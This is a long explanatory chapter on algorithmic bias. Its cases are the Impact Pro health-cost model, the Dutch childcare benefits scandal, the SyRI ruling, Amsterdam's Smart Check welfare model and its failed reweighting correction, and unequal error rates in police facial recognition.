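If no better label is available, removing some inputs can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to train two models to predict cost, one on all the available inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other on current health alone. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had.

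They explain this with a formula for what extra inputs do to the average squared error in predicting need:

Change in error = V − 2C

V is the variation that the extra inputs add to the predictions among patients who are otherwise alike, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the same patients' actual need. The extra inputs improve the prediction of need only if 2C is greater than V. If two patients are equally ill but one had higher bills last year, a cost model predicts that this patient will cost more again. This makes the model better at predicting cost, but may not make it better at predicting need.

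The commercial score already left out race, so the comparison does not show how removing only past spending would change that score. This re-analysis also cannot show whether the original finding holds at other hospitals, because the released data are synthetic to protect patients' privacy.

### The problem of measuring need

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. A condition usually enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it, and *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that diagnosis codes are used mainly for billing and can be wrong. In the Obermeyer study, Black patients were sicker than White patients but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94. If fewer visits led to more missed diagnoses, the real difference in illness was larger than 26.3%, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate Black patients' needs.

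*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with diabetes. Its example of a better label uses blood tests given to a whole population, which also detect undiagnosed diabetes. Ordinary hospital records don't fully solve the problem, because they contain test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need:

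- It must not depend on the training label or on the data used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use.
- It must come from outside the model's own data pipeline.

Blood tests come closer to meeting these conditions than diagnosis codes, which were among Impact Pro's inputs. Under the framework, if no available measure qualifies, the equity check is informative only, and the developer should obtain a better measure before relying on the result.

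*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a statistical method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table from a sample of 1,024 patients. But a method that compares existing labels cannot supply a diagnosis that no doctor made. Even perfect records of illness would not show which patients the programme would help most, because those patients are not necessarily the sickest. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients would benefit most because measuring the benefit to each patient is much harder.

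### Race in clinical formulas

Unlike Impact Pro, some medical formulas deliberately include race. A standard formula for kidney function used to raise the estimate by about 16% for Black patients, which could make their kidneys look healthier and delay specialist care. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a replacement that does not use race.

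In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski objects to a general move towards leaving race out of risk assessments. He argues that omitting a variable that helps predict illness can harm patient care, and that anyone recommending it should show that the social benefit outweighs the harm. He quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and others, according to which including race may improve a model aimed at the right target, but a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. Whether to include race is therefore a separate question from whether the target is sound, and critics of the kidney formula could accept its target and still object to its adjustment for race.

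A formula that doesn't use race can also disadvantage one racial group. An academic organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) cited studies of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure in very sick patients. It said the score's errors in predicting death would be expected to divert resources from Black patients.

### What American rules require

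New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The regulators called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* instead treats Impact Pro as a lawful system that wronged patients. The regulators' letter did not settle whether the system was lawful, because it was a demand rather than a court ruling.

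Federal rules became more specific in 2024. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation under it, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applied the ban to software and other tools that support decisions about care. The regulation also requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* gave 1 May 2025 as the compliance deadline, but noted that the government's enforcement plans were unclear.

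The duty to look for risky tools would probably cover the Impact Pro score, but only because age and sex were among its inputs. A cost model that used none of the listed traits could have the same racial bias without triggering that duty, although the general ban would still apply. Asking hospitals to identify what each tool is trained to predict, and to check that against another measure of need, would address the fault more directly.

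In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule concerning gender identity, but the rule's other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) narrowed another federal protection. It removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department had made the same change to its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals to make decisions based on race to avoid trouble with regulators. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association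 of aged-care providers, reported that the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* had objected that the Justice Department's version would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to find and remedy. Intent would be hard to prove in the case of Impact Pro, because its developer chose a label that was standard in the industry and left race out. The Human Rights Committee's definition of discrimination covers effects as well as purposes, but under HHS's Title VI rules an unjustified effect is no longer enough to establish a violation.

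## Dutch welfare fraud models and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

The developer of Impact Pro left race out of the inputs, but the Dutch tax authority included whether applicants had Dutch citizenship in its model for checking claims for childcare benefit, which helps working parents pay for nurseries and childminders. The resulting scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. With that scandal in mind, Amsterdam went to unusual lengths to make its own welfare fraud model fair.

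### How the tax authority chose families to check

The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. An official then reviewed the high-scoring ones by hand, with no explanation for the scores. The authority could stop a family's payments while it investigated.

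Amnesty's researchers found that the yes-or-no citizenship question gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Two parents with identical claims but different passports could get different scores, so the model failed Žliobaitė's twin test. But most of the parents whom the authority wrongly accused were migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and many children of migrants are Dutch citizens, so the citizenship question cannot fully explain who was wrongly accused.

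The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that officials had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud, and that the tax authority had kept records of dual nationality it no longer needed. The regulator judged these practices unlawful and the use of nationality in the model discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it.

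Amnesty described the use of nationality as racial profiling. It wants a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to score people as potential crime or fraud suspects, according to Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. A ban on nationality as an input is easy to apply, but a ban on proxies is much harder because income, family size and address history all differ somewhat between nationalities, and a model with none of them would have little information left to use.

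### The model and the recovery rules

A high score led to a check, but the sum the tax authority then demanded was what ruined families. For years the authority held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to no benefit for that year, so a small gap in the paperwork could mean repaying the whole year's benefit.

An invented example shows how the harm from the biased model differs from the harm from the all-or-nothing rule. Two groups each contain 1,000 families, and every family receives €10,000 a year. The authority checks 80 families in the first group and 40 in the second, and one in ten of those checked cannot account for €500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, these families must repay the full €10,000, so the first group repays €80,000 and the second €40,000. A fair model that led to 60 checks in each group would make the two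 sums equal, but families would still repay €120,000 in total. If parents had to repay only the missing €500, the total would be €6,000 with either model, though the first group would still repay twice as much as the second under the biased one.

A ruling by the Hague District Court on 25 November 2026 concerned the second kind of harm. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the authority had reclaimed large sums from one mother in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. It took part of the money by cutting her housing, healthcare and child allowances, and her debts grew until the family was in severe financial distress. The state had already accepted liability to the mother, and the court held it liable to her children too, because the Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges the government to weigh a child's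 interests in its decisions. The court called the case exceptional and said the ruling did not make the state liable to every affected child. The recoveries began before the model existed, so removing nationality from the model could not have prevented all of this family's losses.

### Victims and compensation in 2026

Nobody has a firm count of the victims. The Pulitzer Center article puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000 over six years. The government first expected to compensate several thousand people but ended up paying 44,000 people, most of them at least €30,000. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), seven people close to the process told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims, which would leave at most 24,000 who were.

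The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. The government treated parents as victims if the authority had not written, since they then had no chance to defend themselves. Officials warned early on that the authority's records showed many such letters, but their superiors assumed the records were incomplete and would not let staff use them. The government's auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. It will not ask for the compensation back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

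Many parents are still waiting to be compensated for losses beyond the standard payment. The government had finished nearly all the individual assessments by the start of 2026, according to its progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026*. It aims to make an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. In September, Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675. In October, the government sent parliament a bill that sets clearer deadlines for municipal support and gives parents abroad the same terms as those in the Netherlands, according to Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

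Some families lost custody of their children after the authority's demands put them in debt, and money cannot repair that harm. The government had promised to review every such case, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now.

### The SyRI ruling

While the childcare scandal was still unfolding, The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind another Dutch system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication). SyRI combined data from different government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 12 of the UDHR protects much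 the same interests.

Article 8 allows a state to interfere with the right to privacy where necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the SyRI legislation did not strike that balance. Outsiders could not see how the system worked or verify its results, and the law did too little to limit which data the government could combine and for what purpose. The court declared the legislation non-binding (Dommering, 2020).

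The ruling rested on privacy, but discrimination was part of the court's reasoning. The government used SyRI in what it called problem neighbourhoods, and Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* describes a substantial risk of discrimination and stigma there based on income and ethnicity. The court could not tell how large that risk was because the government would not disclose the risk model. This secrecy counted heavily against the Dutch state, although secrecy had not been enough for Eric Loomis to win his case in Wisconsin. Adding a fairness term to SyRI's learning objective would not have met the court's main objection, because nobody outside the government could have checked that it worked.

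### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers screen every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, with fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones and no bias against vulnerable groups. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year.

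Unlike the tax authority, Amsterdam was open about its model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents in 2023 and received them at once. It published its findings in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

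Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each input, such as an applicant's assets, showing how the risk rises or falls with it. The model adds the curves together to produce a score, so a reader can see how much each input contributed. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including past benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

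The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether each application had been "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. The labels also depended on earlier investigators' judgement, so any prejudice in their work could pass into the model, much as policing affects the arrest records behind COMPAS.

### The first bias and the correction

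The first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently on every measure that Lighthouse Reports calculated.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

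The pattern resembles that of COMPAS. Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were also much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The city chose to equalise the third row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it reasoned that every group should bear the burden of needless investigations equally. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center article, men were also 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

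The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that some records counted more than others in the average loss. Suppose 40 of the 100 Western applicants in the data and 60 of the 100 non-Western applicants are investigation-worthy. The team can give each record the following weight.

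| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 records × 1.25 = 50 | 60 records × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 records × 0.83 = 50 | 40 records × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, both groups are investigation-worthy at the same rate. Suppose non-Western applicants tend to have more addresses on file. A model trained on the unweighted data would treat a long address history as suspicious partly because it is more common in that group. Reweighting removes the part of the link that comes from the difference between groups and keeps any link within each group. The numbers in this example are invented, but Smart Check's weights moved in the same directions. The team used nationality to set the weights but kept it out of the model's inputs, as Žliobaitė recommends.

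On past data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the two groups now differed more in how often a flag was wrong, as expected from the mathematics of the COMPAS dispute. Full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared relatively worse after the correction. The team had not tried to correct for parenthood or sex.

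The city then listed Smart Check in the national Dutch Algorithm Register, stating that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The Participation Council's objections

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. They cut the number of inputs and removed age in response to its feedback, but the council stopped taking part after six months.

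In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Proportionality is also part of the legal test for justifying indirect discrimination. Arithmetic supports the council's concern. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 970 would flag 97 honest people, about four for every fraudster it caught. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and that its caseworkers already investigated innocent people.

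Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. Balancing errors between migrants and non-migrants does not balance them for migrant women, or for those in a particular neighbourhood. Each further division leaves fewer records to detect a problem with. De Zwart thought the city had applied every tool recommended for responsible AI to something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

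### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on real applications, nearly 1,600 in all. The bias reappeared, but against different people.

| | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women wrongly flagged more often | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |
| First model, before the pilot | Men 14% more often | Non-Dutch about 30% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Not corrected | Almost equal |
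| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women 22% more often | Dutch nationals more often |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not tested for. The model missed its other aims too, because it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

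After ending the pilot, Amsterdam returned to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a choice. The city promised a report on caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

### Why the correction failed on new applicants

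The model was trained on people whom investigators had already picked out as suspicious, and more than half of them turned out to be investigation-worthy. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients overall. A model trained on data where problems are common tends to overestimate risk where they are rarer, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have reduced the number of needless investigations.

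The reversal by nationality is harder to explain, but the fairness measure may be one cause. The first model's figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in the test data had nothing to investigate. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 16 out of every 100 people in each group, and so passes the city's test. It has then flagged 30% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 40% of the non-Dutch ones. If those two rates stay the same but 90% of new applicants in both groups have nothing to investigate, the same model will wrongly flag 27 out of every 100 Dutch applicants and 36 out of every 100 non-Dutch ones, and fail the test.

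This example shows that a false positive share equalised across groups in one population may not stay equal in another. However, the shift in the example hurts non-Dutch applicants, while the pilot's errors fell more heavily on Dutch ones, so something else must also have changed. The most likely explanation is that ordinary Dutch applicants differed from the Dutch people investigators had singled out in the past, so the links between inputs and labels that the weights had corrected no longer held. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags in each group. Lighthouse Reports found it difficult to identify the cause.

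Investigating a random sample of applications would have given the team better training data, but it would also have meant investigating many more people without cause. The city did try something similar on a smaller scale before the pilot, when staff rechecked applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. But because those checks covered only flagged applications, they could not reveal what the model had missed. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened, which for Smart Check meant after it had affected real applicants.

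### Denmark, France and Sweden

Denmark's welfare agency used foreign ties openly, as the Dutch tax authority had. In November 2024, Amnesty International described an algorithm called Model Abroad, which flags benefit recipients for fraud investigation if they have medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Another, Really Single, looks for people who may be hiding a partner, and can flag married couples who live apart because of a disability. The agency replied that citizenship is not sensitive personal information, but Amnesty disagrees because citizenship can reveal a person's ethnicity or migration status.

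According to the same research, 90% of the cases opened because of Model Abroad did not involve fraud (Fortune, 2024). That figure shows serious harm to innocent people, but measuring discrimination would require the error rates for people with and without foreign ties. Amsterdam published figures of that kind for Smart Check. France's family benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have taken it to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes.

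Amnesty has called on Sweden's social insurance agency to stop using its fraud-detection system immediately. According to Computer Weekly, the agency disclosed too little for Amnesty to tell how the EU's AI Act would classify the system, but Amnesty considers the evidence of discrimination strong enough to justify shutting it down.

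## Police facial recognition and unequal error rates

Facial recognition software can learn from much more reliable labels than COMPAS, Impact Pro or Smart Check could, because two photographs either show the same person or don't, whereas officials can disagree about whether a welfare application deserves investigation. The software's error rates still differ by race and sex, and American police have jailed people because of false matches.

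### How a face search works

Police start with a picture of someone they want to identify, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. The developer trains the network on labelled photographs so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. In the simplest search, the software compares the new template with that of every photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.

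The police can ask for a fixed number of the best-scoring photographs, or only for those that score above a threshold. With a fixed number, the software returns candidates even when the person is not in the database, all of them wrong. A high threshold prevents most of these false matches but misses more correct ones, especially when a picture is blurred or many years old. The scores are not probabilities, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests this software. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person.

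### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

A facial recognition system usually applies the same threshold to every search because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. But photos of two different people get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. At a single threshold, one algorithm that NIST tested wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

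According to NIST, false match rates differ between groups because developers do not train on diverse enough photographs and do not train their algorithms to equalise those rates. The second cause is the problem with average loss that the twelve-month lending rule illustrated. Better cameras would not solve the problem of false matches, which occur between strangers even in excellent photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that bad lighting on dark skin leads to missed matches instead.

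A tiny false match rate can become a large one when the software searches a big database. NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which false matches occur only between people of the same sex.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the database | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Average false matches per search | 0.2 | 0.008 |
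| Searches with at least one false match | 18% | 0.8% |

If the false match rate is f and the database holds N photographs of the relevant group, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which is close to N × f when that product is small. Among people who are not in this database, women are more than twenty times as likely as men to be falsely matched, even though women make up only a fifth of it.

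The British police database described below holds about 19 million photographs. If 2 million of them showed people of the same sex as the person sought and similar in appearance, then even at the men's rate in the table, 18% of searches for people not in the database would produce a false match. Some algorithms don't compare photographs one by one, and their false matches may not increase with database size in this way, so NIST recommends testing them separately.

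### From Gender Shades to current tests

Public concern about the problem grew after *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding that person in a database, so these figures do not measure how often police searches go wrong.

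NIST tested the search task itself in a 2019 study that used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Not every algorithm had this problem. The most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, so a police force did not have to give up accuracy to get more equal results.

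The December 2025 edition of NIST's leaderboard guide still reports more false matches for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young, though with exceptions. These differences are much larger than those in missed matches. They also vary widely between algorithms. The estimated false match rate for West African women was about 4 times that for Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

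### The British police database

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database holds photographs police took of people in custody. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the search software, version 5.5 of a product by the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) reports the results.

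The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, from a 2022 test of different software. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also searched for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the database. The table shows the share of these searches that wrongly returned somebody, and its last row shows the share of correct matches the software found when the person was in the database.

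| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct matches found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

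At a match threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women was about a hundred times that for white women. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of correct matches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. A false positive harms someone whose custody photograph the police already hold and who may now become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture.

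Who the police search for also affects who ends up on the list. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the people sought had the same ethnic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black people made up about 10% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.7 they made up 25% of the wrong top candidates.

The authorities have not disclosed the threshold the police use, but the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or below, where the gaps between groups were large.

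Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

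The figures behind that fall mix correct and false matches, so they do not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of correct matches. If police pictures were as clear as the volunteers' photographs, most of the lost leads would have been false. Security footage is often much worse, so the police probably lost some real leads as well.

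The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Two elected police commissioners, writing for their national association, the APCC, concluded that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

### A more equal replacement

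The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that fairness measures conflict does not apply when prediction is perfect, and software can come close to that when it compares clear photographs of faces.

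The result is limited because the volunteers' photographs were generally good and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one. A false match rate too small to detect in the test could still matter in use. Unequal errors also returned outside the best range of thresholds. At one very strict threshold, the algorithm found 95% of correct matches for Black men and 90% for Black women. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026.

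The police might have reduced the bias sooner by updating their existing software. Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time of the test, and the company told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

### Wrongful arrests and the human check

The Home Office says a trained operator and then an investigator check every possible match, and that police seek other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

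Human review of facial recognition matches is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, argues that software is now far better than people at comparing pictures of strangers, particularly when those people are tired or untrained (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*). A search also makes the reviewer's task harder, because it picks out the people in a large database who look most like the suspect.

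One of Grother's examples is the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Detroit shop. Michigan State Police ran a search with a poor-quality still from the security video, and the software returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, which added almost no evidence because the software had already selected him for looking like the man in the video. Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people solely because of a face search or a line-up that directly follows one.

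Police have since made similar mistakes. They detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking while she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent six months in jail after a false match and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

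The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen in June. These cases are too few to measure racial differences, and the counts leave out anyone who never learned that a face search had led to their arrest.

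On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of a federal court in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A detective in the city of Florence had allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraud suspect, although the department's policy treated a match only as a lead. Police arrested and jailed Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit or grant the detective immunity at this stage, but has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. The rule protects people of every race and would apply even if the software had equal error rates.

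### Would equal accuracy be enough?

An algorithm that made no errors would prevent arrests like these, but it would also let the police identify everyone who walked past a camera. The UDHR protects privacy and, in Article 20, peaceful assembly. People may avoid a demonstration if they expect the police to record who attended, and better accuracy makes that fear more reasonable. Moscow police used facial recognition to find a man who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. They found the right man, but in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

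This objection applies most strongly to live facial recognition, in which cameras scan everyone who passes and compare them with a watchlist. During a six-month trial in Croydon, in south London, people passed the cameras about 470,000 times and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 scans, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Training the algorithm to treat groups equally would leave this ratio almost unchanged.

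The police reply that the arrests matter. One in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail unless it keeps up with criminals' use of technology. Gikay (2026), responding to a government consultation, opposes blanket bans. But the arrest total does not show how many arrests were for serious crimes, or how many suspects the police would have found anyway. The argument is stronger for searches after a serious crime, because the police are then looking for one suspect rather than scanning a crowd. Such searches can also identify missing or dead people.

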